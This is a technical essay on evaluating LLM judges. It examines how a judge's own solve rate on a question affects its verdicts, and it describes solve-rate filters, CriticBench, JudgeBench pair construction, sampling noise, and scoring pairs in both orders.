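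A correct solution helps a judge less in programming than in mathematics, because two correct answers to a mathematics problem usually match, while two correct programs can look entirely different. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *CodeJudge-Eval*, give the example of finding the number no larger than x whose digits have the greatest sum, choosing the largest number if there is a tie. A model wrote a correct program for this, then accepted an incorrect one. The faulty program lowers the first digit that isn't a 9 and replaces everything after it with 9s. This works for 521, where it returns 499. For 48, it returns 39, although 48 has the same digit sum and is larger. To find this error using its own program, the judge would have had to work through both programs on an input like 48.

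### Whether to keep the questions a judge can solve

These failures are a reason not to drop every question the judge can solve. Two thirds of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong verdicts on MATH were on questions it had solved, and for DeepSeek 32B the share was over 90%. A test set without those questions would miss most of the mistakes these judges make in mathematics. These mistakes also matter in practice, because a judge used to train or rank models will see many questions it can solve.

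The best answer to this objection is to keep the solved questions but score them separately, because the two kinds of failure need different remedies. If a judge misjudges a question it can solve, a developer can have it answer the question separately and use that answer as the reference, or train it as Sun and colleagues did. If the judge can't solve the question, it needs a reference from elsewhere or the ability to check answers. A combined score could also hide that a remedy helps on one subset and harms on the other, as using GPT-4o's own answers as references did in Krumdick and colleagues' study.

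Solved questions are also a useful control because they help explain why a judge scores poorly on questions it can't solve. Suppose a judge is right on 55% of the pairs it can't solve. If it is right on 95% of the pairs it can solve, it evidently understands the task and follows the instructions, so the low score probably comes from limits in its knowledge or its ability to check answers. If it is right on only 60% of the pairs it can solve, the problem may be the prompt, a preference for longer responses, or something else unrelated to the difficulty of the questions.

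### Judging correctly without being able to solve

Oh and colleagues also found correct verdicts on questions the judge had answered wrongly. GPT-4 was asked which two musical notes have no flats and answered B and E, but the reference answer is C and F. When GPT-4 later judged the answer "B and E", it correctly marked it wrong. The researchers see such verdicts as a reason to distrust a judge, since it isn't grading by what it appears to know. But a weak model needs to give such verdicts if it is to supervise a stronger one, provided that they come from something better than luck or a habit of accepting answers.

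In this study, judges often accepted another model's correct answer to a question they had failed. GPT-3.5 did so 73% of the time, GPT-4 78% and PaLM-2 89%. A habit of accepting answers explains many of these correct judgments. GPT-3.5 also accepted 68% of wrong answers to questions it had solved, so its 73% is weak evidence of skill. GPT-4 was far more selective, so its 78% is stronger evidence, although it rests on only 45 answers. Oh and colleagues don't report how often each judge accepted wrong answers to questions it had failed, which we would need to know to settle the matter.

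A similar problem affects a comparison by Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025). Their project, *UQ*, collects questions nobody has yet answered and uses models to screen proposed answers. They tested the screening on questions with known answers from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of these questions correctly but judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy, which they take as evidence that checking is easier than solving. However, a judge can give the right yes-or-no verdict without knowing anything about the subject. Based on the reported precision and recall, only about 13% of the 500 answers in their main comparison of screening methods were correct. A judge that rejected every answer would therefore have been right about 87% of the time, more often than the most accurate method, which reached 85.4%.

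That method had o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each check an answer in several rounds, and accepted it only if both approved. Of the accepted answers, 40% were correct, three times the overall rate, but the method missed three quarters of all the correct answers. Nie and colleagues don't separate the questions the judges could solve from those they couldn't, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the latter.

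### Solving and judging the same questions

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, had four models both solve the questions and judge the pairs in their benchmark. It has 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong response from GPT-4o to a question that it sometimes gets right. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts count as wrong. The percentages for mathematics, coding and all four subject areas together are:

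| Model | Role | Mathematics (56) | Coding (42) | Overall (350) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Solver | 58.9 | 73.8 | 54.6 |
| | Judge | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Solver | 60.7 | 88.1 | 64.6 |
| | Judge | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Solver | 67.9 | 66.7 | 57.7 |
| | Judge | 69.6 | 50.0 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Solver | 37.5 | 64.3 | 40.3 |
| | Judge | 64.3 | 26.2 | 47.1 |

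Tan and colleagues conclude that mistakes are easier to spot in mathematics than in code, and that a model's ability to judge is closely tied to its ability to solve. On code, every model solved between 6 and 16 more questions than it judged correctly. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because a judge that guessed separately for each order of the answers would score only 25%, about what Gemini scored as a judge of code.

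The mathematics result is less consistent. The published table gives Llama's solving scores as 67.86% in reasoning and 63.27% in mathematics, but these seem to be swapped, because 67.86% is 38 of the 56 mathematics questions and isn't a whole number of the 98 reasoning questions. If so, Llama judged just one more mathematics question correctly than it solved. Claude judged three more, GPT-4o nine more and Gemini fifteen more.

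The totals show little about which questions GPT-4o both solved and judged correctly. It solved 191 of the 350 questions and judged 198 pairs correctly. Those correct judgments could cover all 191 questions it solved and only 7 that it failed, or all 159 it failed and only 39 that it solved. The totals for mathematics and coding narrow this range a little. In mathematics, GPT-4o solved 33 questions and judged 42 pairs correctly, so at least 9 of its correct judgments were on questions it had failed. In coding, it solved 31 questions and judged 25 pairs correctly, so it misjudged at least 6 questions that it had solved.

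### How much of this is luck

Suppose a judge sees each pair of responses once and must pick one. If it either identifies the correct response or picks at random, then on average it is right by chance as often as it is wrong. Subtracting the number of wrong verdicts from the number of right ones therefore estimates how many verdicts were right without relying on chance.

For the questions that Qwen2.5-7B failed in the study by Sun and colleagues, luck would explain about half of the right verdicts on MATH (11 of the 23 points), three quarters on MMLU-Pro (20 of 27) and all of them on GPQA. This estimate overstates the role of luck if the judge sometimes picks the wrong response because it makes the same mistake, since lucky guesses don't offset such errors. Even the remaining right verdicts may not come from checking, because the model may have solved the problem on a second attempt while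 judging or preferred the correct response for its style.

Scoring both orders makes lucky guesses rarer, but how much rarer depends on how the judge guesses. GPT-4o failed 23 of the mathematics questions in JudgeBench. If it guessed separately in each order, it would be right both times on about 6 of them. If something irrelevant, such as length, made it choose the same response in both orders, it would be right on 11 or 12. If it also correctly judged all 33 questions that it solved, it would score between 69% and 79%. It actually scored 75%, so solve-and-compare with some guessing could explain the whole advantage of judging over solving. But given the solve-to-judge gap, GPT-4o probably misjudged some of the questions it solved. To score 75% after misjudging 5 of those 33, it would have to be right in both orders on 14 of the 23 it failed, which is more than we would expect from either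 kind of guessing.

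## Choosing questions by few-shot solve rate

A judge that fails a question once may solve it on the next attempt, so developers can sort questions more reliably by the judge's solve rate over several attempts. If a stronger model also answers the questions, developers can keep the ones that it usually solves and the judge usually doesn't. These resemble the questions a weak judge would face when supervising a strong model.

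### The filter step by step

The developers start with a pool of questions that have trusted answers, the judge they want to test, and a stronger model.

1. Put a few worked examples in front of each question, then sample k answers from the judge and k from the stronger model. The prompt contains no candidate responses.
2. Mark every answer against the trusted one, using a program where possible.
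3. Compute the judge's solve rate r_J and the stronger model's solve rate r_S. The solve-rate difference is Δ = r_S − r_J.
4. Keep the question if r_J is at most a chosen ceiling a and Δ is at least a chosen minimum d.

*Where Larger Models Excel* (2026), a study of how larger and smaller models reason, defines the difference the same way and keeps the questions where that difference is large enough.

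Suppose the developers take eight samples from each model and set the ceiling at 25% and the minimum difference at 50 percentage points. Here is what happens to three questions:

| Stronger model | Judge | Difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7/8 | 1/8 | 75 points | Keep |
| 8/8 | 7/8 | 12.5 points | Drop, because the judge can solve it |
| 0/8 | 0/8 | 0 points | Drop, because it is too hard for both models or has a wrong trusted answer |

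If the judge's mistakes never match the wrong response in a pair, solve-and-compare is right (1 + s)/2 of the time, where s is the judge's solve rate. That is 94% on a question the judge solves seven times in eight, and 56% on one it solves once in eight. A judge that scores 80% on questions it solves only once in eight is probably doing something other than comparing answers.

Requiring a minimum difference between the two models' solve rates also limits the judge's solve rate. The stronger model can't solve more than 100% of its attempts, so if the difference is at least d, the judge solves at most 1 − d. A minimum difference of 75 points therefore makes a 25% ceiling on the judge's solve rate redundant. If the minimum is only 12.5 points, the judge could still solve up to 87.5% of its attempts, so the ceiling is needed to exclude questions it usually solves.

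The worked examples show both models how to format the answer, so that the judge doesn't get a low solve rate only because the marking program couldn't read its output. But *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) notes that models often score higher when they reason step by step without examples. The choice of examples can matter too. With three different sets, GPT-4o-mini scored 57.8%, 60.1% and 77.0% on the same dataset. The judge may fail a question under one prompt and solve it under another, so it would be safer to run the filter both with and without examples and use the higher of the judge's two rates. For the same reason, the judge should have as much room to reason during the filter as it will have when judging.

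Multiple-choice questions need a higher solve-rate ceiling. A judge that picks at random among four options in each of eight samples gets two right on average. With a ceiling of 25%, the filter will therefore drop about a third of the questions the judge knows nothing about. It will keep every question where the judge gives the same wrong option each time. A strict ceiling thus favours questions on which the judge has a firm misconception over those where it is only guessing, and a judge with a firm misconception is especially likely to share the mistake in a wrong response.

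### Why a low solve rate is not enough

Keeping every question with a low r_J would be simpler and wouldn't require the stronger model, but it would concentrate questions that have a wrong trusted answer or several defensible answers. The judge's solve rate is low on those questions too.

In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models answered 3,076 questions from four medical question sets, and all twelve missed 107 of them. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, then checked the trusted answers and flagged 65 of the 107 (61%) as wrong, outdated or ambiguous. It flagged only 60 of the 445 questions (13%) on which the four leading models disagreed. The 61% may be too high, because Claude could make the same mistakes as the twelve models. Even so, the contrast suggests that a question is much more likely to be sound if at least one strong model gets it right.

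Some developers send doubtful questions to people instead. *ARCH-B* (2026) started with 2,200 generated questions and tried each on four models. At most half of the models were right on 1,013 questions, including 147 that no model got right. People then reviewed all 1,013, since a question that every model misses could be difficult, ambiguous or invalid. *AutoSciBench* (2026) first has a language model decide, using only what the solver could see, whether a question leads to a single checkable answer. If the question passes, *AutoSciBench* then checks whether all, some or none of the attempts succeeded.

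Failed attempts can also help identify wrong reference answers. For mathematics and science training questions, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats several attempts that agree with each other but not with the reference answer as a sign that the reference is wrong. If all eight of the stronger model's attempts at a question give 42 and the reference answer is 24, the reference answer needs checking. If the attempts give eight different numbers, the question is probably just hard.

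The stronger model also supplies responses for the test. Each pair needs a correct response, which the model can't provide for a question it never solves. If it solves a question in seven of eight attempts, it provides seven correct responses that the judge could rarely have written, and the failed attempt can serve as the wrong response.

Educational testing has long used a similar measure called discrimination, which is how well an item separates more able students from less able ones. As *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) explains, a very hard problem that nearly everyone fails has low discrimination. The solve-rate difference is a rough measure of discrimination with only two "students". *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) treats a difference of about 20 points between the weakest and strongest models as meaningful and anything above 50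 points as unusually strong. Those cut-offs apply to whole practices, such as a piece of dietary advice, so they are only a loose guide for single questions.

The main objection to requiring a difference in solve rate is that it removes questions that no available model can answer, which may be the ones where supervision matters most. For those questions, developers need another reason to trust the answer, such as an expert's judgment or a formal proof, and a source of correct responses other than the stronger model. The stronger model's success also doesn't prove that a question is sound. If that model or a closely related one wrote the trusted answers, the stronger model may be repeating the same mistake.

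The choice of model also matters. *DRBENCHER* (2026) generates research questions and uses one model, gpt-oss-120b, to remove the easy ones. When the researchers repeated the filtering with a weaker Llama model, 78.8% of the questions that had passed the first time passed again. They conclude that the choice of model mainly sets how hard the questions are. But about a fifth of the questions didn't pass again, so if developers filter a set with only one of the judges they are testing, the others will be able to solve some of it.

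### Published filters and their thresholds

No published benchmark for judges appears to select its questions by a solve-rate difference, and no published filter seems to compare a model's solve rates with and without worked examples. The four-step filter above generalizes several filters that developers use for other purposes, mostly to choose questions for reinforcement learning. A model trained this way learns from the contrast between its successful and failed attempts, so it learns little from questions it always or never solves.

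The closest match is *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), which ran a weak model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a strong one from the Qwen3 family 16 times each on every question. It removed questions that the weak model solved consistently. It treated questions that the strong model never solved as potentially noisy, and those that the weak model solved more often than the strong one as anomalous. In some subject areas, it also removed questions if the two models' solve rates differed by at most 6/16 and the strong model's rate was at least 75%.

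These rules can keep questions that the weak model often solves. If the strong model solves a question in all 16 attempts and the weak model solves it in nine, the difference is 7/16 and the question stays. That is reasonable for training, where a question the weak model solves half the time is very useful. It would be too loose for testing judges on questions they can't solve, because solve-and-compare would be right on about 78% of the pairs.

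Reflection AI used an even looser rule to filter its web-search training tasks. It kept a task if the strong model's solve rate was at least 12.5 points above the weak model's, or if the weak model never solved it. The second condition includes questions that neither model ever solves, so it would let in many broken questions without the separate checks that remove tasks with invalid reference answers, unreachable web pages or inconsistent grading.

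Other filters use only one model's solve rate, or treat the two models differently:

- *AutoCodeBench* (2025) drops programming problems that a moderately capable model solves in all ten attempts. This removed 25.1% of its Python problems.
- LIMO, a training set described in *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), drops problems that a weak model easily solves and keeps those that a strong model solves in one to three of 32 attempts.
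- Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built a benchmark for reward models and LLM judges. They sampled 32 responses per question from each of four candidate models, and dropped a question for a given candidate if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of its responses were correct. They made exceptions for benchmarks with very few valid options.

The table shows how the filters differ on the same three questions. The stronger model is the candidate in the filter of Frick and colleagues, and the results for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* use the additional rule for small differences.

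| Filter | 7/8 and 1/8 | 8/8 and 7/8 | 0/8 and 0/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General form | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Reflection AI | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| *AutoCodeBench* | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| LIMO | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| Frick and colleagues | Keep | Drop | Drop |

Frick and colleagues make the same three decisions as in the general form, but for a different reason. Their rule depends only on how often the candidate succeeds, because they want a mix of correct and incorrect responses from one model, which JudgeBench also uses. The judge never has to answer the questions, so a question that both the candidate and the judge solved seven times in eight would still pass. The benchmark therefore measures how well a judge separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, but a strong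 judge may be able to solve many of the questions itself.

Two other designs don't measure solve rates. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which tests weak models as judges of stronger models' arguments, creates a gap in ability through its choice of models and datasets. But a weaker model can still solve some questions in a dataset it does poorly on overall, so such a test mixes solved and unsolved questions. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025) selects response pairs by how well three small models judge them, and mainly keeps pairs of medium difficulty. These pairs may be hard to judge because of misleading style or length, even when the judge knows the answer.

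#### When the weaker model does better

Both Reflection AI and the 2025 reinforcement learning study treat a negative difference as a warning sign. Reflection AI says it often means the reference answer is plausible but incorrect. A weak model may make the same mistake as whoever wrote the answer, while a strong model avoids it and gets marked wrong.

But negative differences also have other causes. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compared models of at most 10 billion parameters with models of at least 70 billion on 1,485 problems, and the small models did better on 7.7% of them. Judging by its title, one possible cause is the length of the models' answers rather than faulty labels. Whatever the cause, a question the judge solves more often than the stronger model doesn't belong in a test made up of questions the judge can't solve. The cause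 matters more if developers want to know how many wrong labels their pool contains.

#### How many questions survive

A filter of this kind needs a large pool. In *From Small to Large*, all twelve models were right on 47.1% of the questions and all were wrong on another 3.5%, so about half of the pool couldn't show a difference between any two of them. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar count on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. A question that k of twelve models answer correctly separates k(12 − k) pairs of models, from none when k is 0 or 12 up to 36 when k is 6. Of the 406 questions, 148 separated no models, and 134 accounted for 68.9% of the separations. Even fewer questions will usually separate one particular judge from one particular stronger model.

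### CriticBench

*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023), from Google, is the most detailed early example of choosing test questions for judges by solve rate. It introduced CriticBench, in which the judge looks for flaws in a response and then labels the response correct or incorrect. The questions come from GSM8K, HumanEval (164 Python programming problems) and TruthfulQA (817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions).

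Five sizes of PaLM-2, then Google's main language model, answered the questions. A version trained further on code also answered the programming problems. Each model wrote 64 responses per question, or 100 per programming problem. The prompts contained eight worked examples for GSM8K, five for TruthfulQA and none for HumanEval. Programs marked the responses by comparing final answers or running tests. Removing invalid outputs left about 780,000 responses.

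#### From 780,000 responses to 15,000

Luo and colleagues then picked one correct and one incorrect response for each question and model. They wanted the incorrect response to be convincing, and one picked at random might contain an obvious error that any judge would catch. So they found the most common wrong answer to the question and chose among the responses that gave it. If 50 of 100 responses give the correct answer, 40 give one wrong answer and 10 give another, the incorrect response comes from the 40. For programs, which can't be grouped by final answer, they chose among the incorrect responses that passed the most tests.

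Within each group, they made longer responses more likely to be picked. On GSM8K, every two additional sentences multiplied a response's chance of being picked by about 2.7. Longer reasoning tends to go with correct answers, so a long correct response is less likely to be right by luck, and a long incorrect one is more likely to look persuasive. They also left out the two smallest models' responses, which were very poor.

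#### From 15,000 to 3,000

The final cut was by question. For each question, let f₁ be the number of times the model gave its most common answer and f₂ the number of times it gave the second most common. Luo and colleagues define

certainty score = −log₂(f₂ / f₁).

The score is 0 when the two answers are equally common, 1 when the first is twice as common as the second, and larger when the model nearly always gives the same answer. It requires no knowledge of which answer is right. Where the right answer is known, they use a different ratio,

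correctness rate = (number of correct answers) / (number of times the most common wrong answer occurs).

Suppose 28 of a model's 64 answers are correct, 26 give the same wrong answer and the other ten are scattered. The certainty score is −log₂(26/28) = 0.11, and the correctness rate is 28/26 = 1.08. If 26 were correct and 28 gave the same wrong answer, the certainty score would still be 0.11, but the correctness rate would be 0.93.

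One question in CriticBench has this score of 0.11 and rate of 0.93. Razors cost $4 for a pack of four, the second pack is free, and the buyer has a $2 coupon. The question asks for the price per razor when she buys two packs. The largest version of PaLM-2 included the price of both packs in its response and got 75 cents. When judging that response, the same model counted the second pack as free and got the correct price, 25 cents.

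The researchers kept questions with a correctness rate near 1:

| Source | Correctness rate | Responses kept |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.35 to 1.41 | 1,136 |
| HumanEval | At most 1 | 1,082 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.35 to 2.83 | 1,016 |

For HumanEval, they instead used the ratio of correct to incorrect programs, and removed only the easier problems because the benchmark is small. The final set has 3,234 responses, half of them correct.

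#### Moderate difficulty

Questions with a correctness rate near 1 are moderately difficult for the model. If all of a model's answers to a question are either correct or the same wrong answer, the range for GSM8K corresponds to solve rates between 26% and 59%. The filter drops questions the model never solves, because their correctness rate is 0. Luo and colleagues consider such questions too complex or possibly mislabelled.

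The correctness rate also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a model solves a question once in eight samples. If the other seven answers are all the same, the rate is 1/7 and the question is dropped. If they are all different, the rate is 1 and the question is kept, even though the solve rate is 1/8 in both cases.

However, these questions are useful when a model judges its own responses. Their convincing wrong answers and correctness rates near 1 make solve-and-compare almost no better than guessing, even if the model solves them nearly half the time. Let s be the share of the model's answers that are correct, and w the share that give the most common wrong answer, which is also the answer in the incorrect response. By the formula of Chen and colleagues, solve-and-compare is right on (1 + s − w)/2 of the pairs. When the correctness rate is 1, s equals w and the accuracy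 is exactly 50%, however often the model solves the question. In the example with 28 and 26 answers out of 64, the accuracy is 51.6%.

Choosing questions by solve rate only works for self-judging, because Luo and colleagues measured correctness rates on PaLM-2's own answers. A different judge may solve the same questions every time or never.

#### Results

On the GSM8K and TruthfulQA parts, models of medium size or smaller did about as well as guessing. Among the models without further training after pretraining, only the largest PaLM-2 was noticeably better, and even it reached just 54.14% on HumanEval. When PaLM-2 models judged their own responses, the larger ones did better on GSM8K, but all sizes stayed close to guessing on TruthfulQA. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model can often catch an arithmetic slip by looking again, whereas a false belief that led to a wrong answer will also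 lead to a wrong verdict.

They also tested whether questions that are harder to answer are harder to judge, this time without selecting questions by correctness rate. PaLM-2's verdicts were clearly more accurate when it was more certain. This is roughly what we would expect from solve-and-compare, because PaLM-2's answers on GSM8K were also more often correct when it was more certain. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) later found that harder math problems were also harder to judge.

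The pattern is less reliable across whole models. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) tests whether models can find errors in reasoning about audio recordings. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was relatively good at answering the questions but much weaker at finding errors, while two Gemma models were competitive at finding errors despite moderate accuracy in answering. Solve rates can therefore help developers choose questions for a judge, but they can't replace testing how well it judges.

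Luo and colleagues also used the certainty score to decide when a model should check its own answers. For each GSM8K question, the model sampled 64 answers. If its certainty was below a threshold, it discarded the answers it judged incorrect before taking a majority vote. PaLM-2's accuracy rose from 91.3% to 92.7%, and GPT-4's from 95.8% to 96.2%. The gains are small, but they suggest that a model's verdicts contain some information beyond the frequency of its answers, even when its certainty is low.

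### Sampling noise

A solve rate from a few samples is only an estimate. If the true solve rate is s, the chance of no success in k independent samples is (1 − s)^k. If the judge solves a question 30% of the time, a filter based on four samples has a 0.7⁴ = 24% chance of classifying it as never solved. With sixteen samples, the chance falls to 0.7¹⁶ = 0.3%.

The last column uses the same formula to show how high the true rate could be when every sample fails. At that rate, the chance of seeing no success is 5%.

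| Samples | Chance of no success if the true rate is 30% | Highest plausible rate after no success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | 53% |
| 8 | 5.8% | 31% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 17% |
| 32 | 0.001% | 9% |

The difference between two solve rates is noisier than either rate alone because both estimates vary. Suppose the judge and the stronger model each solve a question half the time, so the true difference is zero. With eight samples from each, the stronger model will appear at least 12.5 points better 40% of the time. The stricter thresholds in the first example, a ceiling of 25% on the judge's solve rate and a minimum difference of 50 points, keep only 3% of such questions. They keep 95% of the questions that the judge solves 10% of the time and the stronger model solves 90% of the time. Eight samples are enough to find very large differences, but not to separate questions the judge solves 20% of the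 time from those it solves 30% of the time.

Selecting questions with low observed solve rates favours those on which the judge happened to be unlucky, so the noise doesn't cancel out. For example, in a pool of 1,000 questions, the judge might never solve 200 and solve each of the other 800 with a probability of 30%. If developers keep every question with no success in four samples, they get the 200 unsolvable questions and about 192 of the others. The judge's observed solve rate on this set is 0%, but its solve rate on new samples would be about 15%.

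If the judge's solve rate really were zero, a score of 57% on pairs would suggest that it was checking the answers. But at a solve rate of 15%, a judge could score 57% just by solving each question and comparing answers, provided it never made the same mistake as the answer it was judging. With sixteen samples per question, only about three of the 800 solvable questions would be wrongly included, and the problem would almost disappear.

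Developers can correct for this by selecting questions on one batch of samples and measuring solve rates on another. *MindLoom* (2026), which generates difficult reasoning questions, uses separate attempts for filtering and evaluation, but only three per question. A question with a true solve rate of 30% has a 34% chance of going unsolved in three attempts, so the filter is weak.

The second batch gives an unbiased estimate of the judge's average solve rate on the selected questions. Developers can use this estimate as s in the solve-and-compare formula. The stronger model also needs a second batch, since the filter favours questions on which its first-batch solve rate was high by chance. If developers use the new samples to discard more questions, they are selecting again and need a third batch to measure solve rates on the remaining questions.

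To save money, they can begin with four samples per question and drop the questions the judge solves at least three times. They can then take twelve more samples for each remaining question and apply the ceiling to all sixteen. The second batch can be smaller because only the average matters. In the example above, four new answers to each of the 392 questions would be enough to estimate the judge's average solve rate to within about two percentage points.

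## Building response pairs from questions a model answers inconsistently

A solve-rate filter chooses questions, but developers also need a correct and an incorrect response to each one to test a judge on pairs. JudgeBench, which Tan and colleagues released in October 2024 and extended in 2025, uses the same samples to choose questions and supply responses. One model answers every question several times, and the benchmark includes mixed-outcome questions, which the model gets right in some samples and wrong in others. JudgeBench's selecting model, the model whose successes and failures determine which questions enter a test set, is GPT-4o.

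### How JudgeBench builds its pairs

The method works on any dataset that has trusted answers and a program that can mark responses against them.

1. Sample k responses to each question from GPT-4o.
2. Mark each response with the program. For multiple-choice, reasoning and mathematics questions, also have GPT-4o-mini mark it with the trusted answer in view, and discard the response if the two disagree.
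3. Drop the question if all of its responses are right or all are wrong.
4. Pair a correct response with an incorrect one.

Tan and colleagues randomly chose 100 questions from each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, 1,400 in all. They don't give a value for k, the number of responses per question, but they count 7,000 responses, which implies five per question. GPT-4o gave both correct and incorrect answers to only 347 of the questions, about a quarter. The researchers then picked 11 pairs at random from each subject, 154 in all.

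The second marker is meant to catch format errors. The prompt required GPT-4o to end by writing the letter of its answer five times, so that the program could find it. When asked which muscle is most active when the jaw moves to the right, GPT-4o correctly chose option I but wrote "IIIIi", and the program marked the response wrong. Without the second check, that response could have become the incorrect half of a pair in which both responses gave the same right answer. The two markers agreed on 97.7% of GPT-4o's responses and disagreed on about 160. That is a lot compared with the 347 mixed-outcome questions, because a single format error can make a question that GPT-4o always solves look mixed.

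| Category | Source of the questions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 154 |
| Reasoning | LiveBench | 98 |
| Mathematics | LiveBench | 56 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 42 |
| Total | | 350 |

The paper's appendix gives 46 mathematics pairs instead of 56, but only 56 fits the total and the published percentages.

When both responses address the question, the correct one is always better, however well the other reads. Tan and colleagues justify this by arguing that a response should first follow the instructions, then be correct, and only then have an appealing style. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is a better response than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't address the question.

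### The premise and what it leaves open

Tan and colleagues expect the pairs to be hard because a model that can't answer a question consistently should also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The solve-and-compare formula gives this some support. Suppose GPT-4o judges its own pairs by answering each question once more, and it answers correctly half the time. If it always makes the same mistake the rest of the time, that mistake is also the one in the wrong response, so it judges 50% of the pairs correctly. If its mistakes never repeat, it judges 75% correctly.

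Inconsistent answers make solve-and-compare less reliable, but they reduce it to chance only in special cases. If GPT-4o gets a question wrong in one sample out of five, it may solve that question 80% of the time, and solve-and-compare would then be right on it at least 80% of the time.

A judge can also do better than it would by answering the question once and picking the response that matches. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. With one attempt, it picks the right response 60% of the time. If it answers 25 times and goes with the majority, it picks the right response about 85% of the time, even though each attempt is still right only 60% of the time. If the question is easier to check than to solve, the judge may not need to solve it to pick the right response.

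The premise is hard to test with JudgeBench. A question that GPT-4o always gets right supplies no wrong response, so there are no pairs from consistently answered questions to compare with the mixed ones. A partial test would be to compare questions that GPT-4o solved in one of five samples with those it solved in four. The nearest evidence is Luo and colleagues' finding that PaLM-2 judged single responses more accurately when its own answers were more consistent.

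Even if the premise holds for GPT-4o, it doesn't carry over to other judges, which may be able to solve the questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently. When Tan and colleagues repeated the procedure using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to select the questions, Claude's score dropped sharply.

### Why both responses come from one model

Tan and colleagues give three reasons not to collect answers from many models and pair any correct one with any incorrect one, although this would be simpler. A weak model's mistakes may be too easy to spot. Models also differ in style, so a judge could learn to prefer one model's style without checking which answer is correct. Finally, a judge may favour its own responses.

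*From Calculation to Adjudication* shows how strongly a judge's verdict can depend on which models wrote the two responses. Eight open models answered questions from three mathematics datasets (GSM8K, MATH and the multiple-choice set AQUA-RAT) and judged the answers from every pair of models. The judge labelled each pair as both correct, only the first correct, only the second correct, or neither correct. It received the answers in both orders, and its score was the average across the two orders.

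The most relevant results are for questions that exactly one of two models answered correctly. Averaged over all pairings, Llama 3.1 70B judged 78% of these correctly on GSM8K, 66% on AQUA-RAT and 72% on MATH. But the large judges' accuracy varied widely, sometimes approaching 100% when the correct answer came from the model that did better on the dataset as a whole and often falling below 20% when it came from the weaker model. The gap in ability between the two models accounted for more than 78% of the variation in judging accuracy across pairings.

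The researchers interpret this as a bias towards stronger models, perhaps because those models write more convincingly. To look for evidence of this, they trained simple classifiers to predict each judge's verdicts. One version used only the frequencies of words in the two answers. The other used only short sequences of parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb, so it had no access to the numbers or the argument. Across four judges, the classifiers predicted between 69% and 76% of verdicts correctly, with those using word frequencies doing slightly better.

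These figures don't show that judges ignore the reasoning in most cases, although the study comes close to concluding that. The classifiers predicted all verdicts, including those on pairs where both answers were correct. If a judge very often decides that both answers are correct, a classifier that always predicts that verdict will be right just as often, so 70% may be less impressive than it sounds. Style can also be a sign of correctness. If sentence patterns show which model wrote an answer, and that model is usually right, a classifier could use them to predict the verdicts of a judge that examined every step and never considered style.

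The preference for stronger models has another possible explanation. When a strong model misses a question that a weak one gets right, often the question is misleading or the weak model was lucky. If the question is misleading, a judge that is also a strong model is likely to give the same wrong answer. A judge that solves the question and compares answers should therefore have very low accuracy on these pairs, even if style doesn't affect its verdicts.

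Both explanations are good reasons to take the two responses from one model. A judge then can't score well by recognising the stronger author. The responses in JudgeBench are also similar in length, averaging 562 tokens (word fragments) for the correct ones and 561 for the incorrect ones. Length could still be a cue within a category, because if correct responses were longer in mathematics and shorter in coding, the differences could cancel out in the overall averages.

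Taking both responses from one model also lets researchers change the style of a pair without making its label unreliable. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure how such changes affect judges by rewriting both responses in a more polished style or padding the incorrect one with irrelevant text. On benchmarks that pair different models and use human votes as labels, a rewrite may invalidate the vote, because voters may have reacted to the original wording. In JudgeBench, a wrong response is still wrong after a rewrite that preserves its meaning. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o for the rewriting to keep other models' styles out of the pairs.

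The drawback is that both answers in a pair come from one model, while a judge that ranks models compares answers from different models. For ranking, a preference for the stronger model can even help. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, the large judges consistently chose more answers from the better model of a pair, and the small ones did so for over 90% of pairs. But using the judges to select individual answers improved accuracy very little. The answers Llama 3.1 70B chose were on average only 0.3 percentage points more accurate than those of the better model alone, and the gain with Qwen 2.5 14B was 0.9 points. A majority vote among the two models' answers and the judge's own answer was, on average, at least as accurate as letting the judge choose.

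### Scoring in both orders

Tan and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders because judges sometimes prefer whichever response comes first. The judge is scored as correct if it picks the correct response both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Any other combination counts as wrong.

This rule changes what a judge can score without knowing anything:

| How the judge chooses | Expected score |
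|---|---|
| Flips a coin each time | 25% |
| Picks the correct response, the incorrect one or a tie with equal probability | 33% |
| Always picks the response shown first | 0% |
| Always picks the longer response, if length is unrelated to correctness | 50% |

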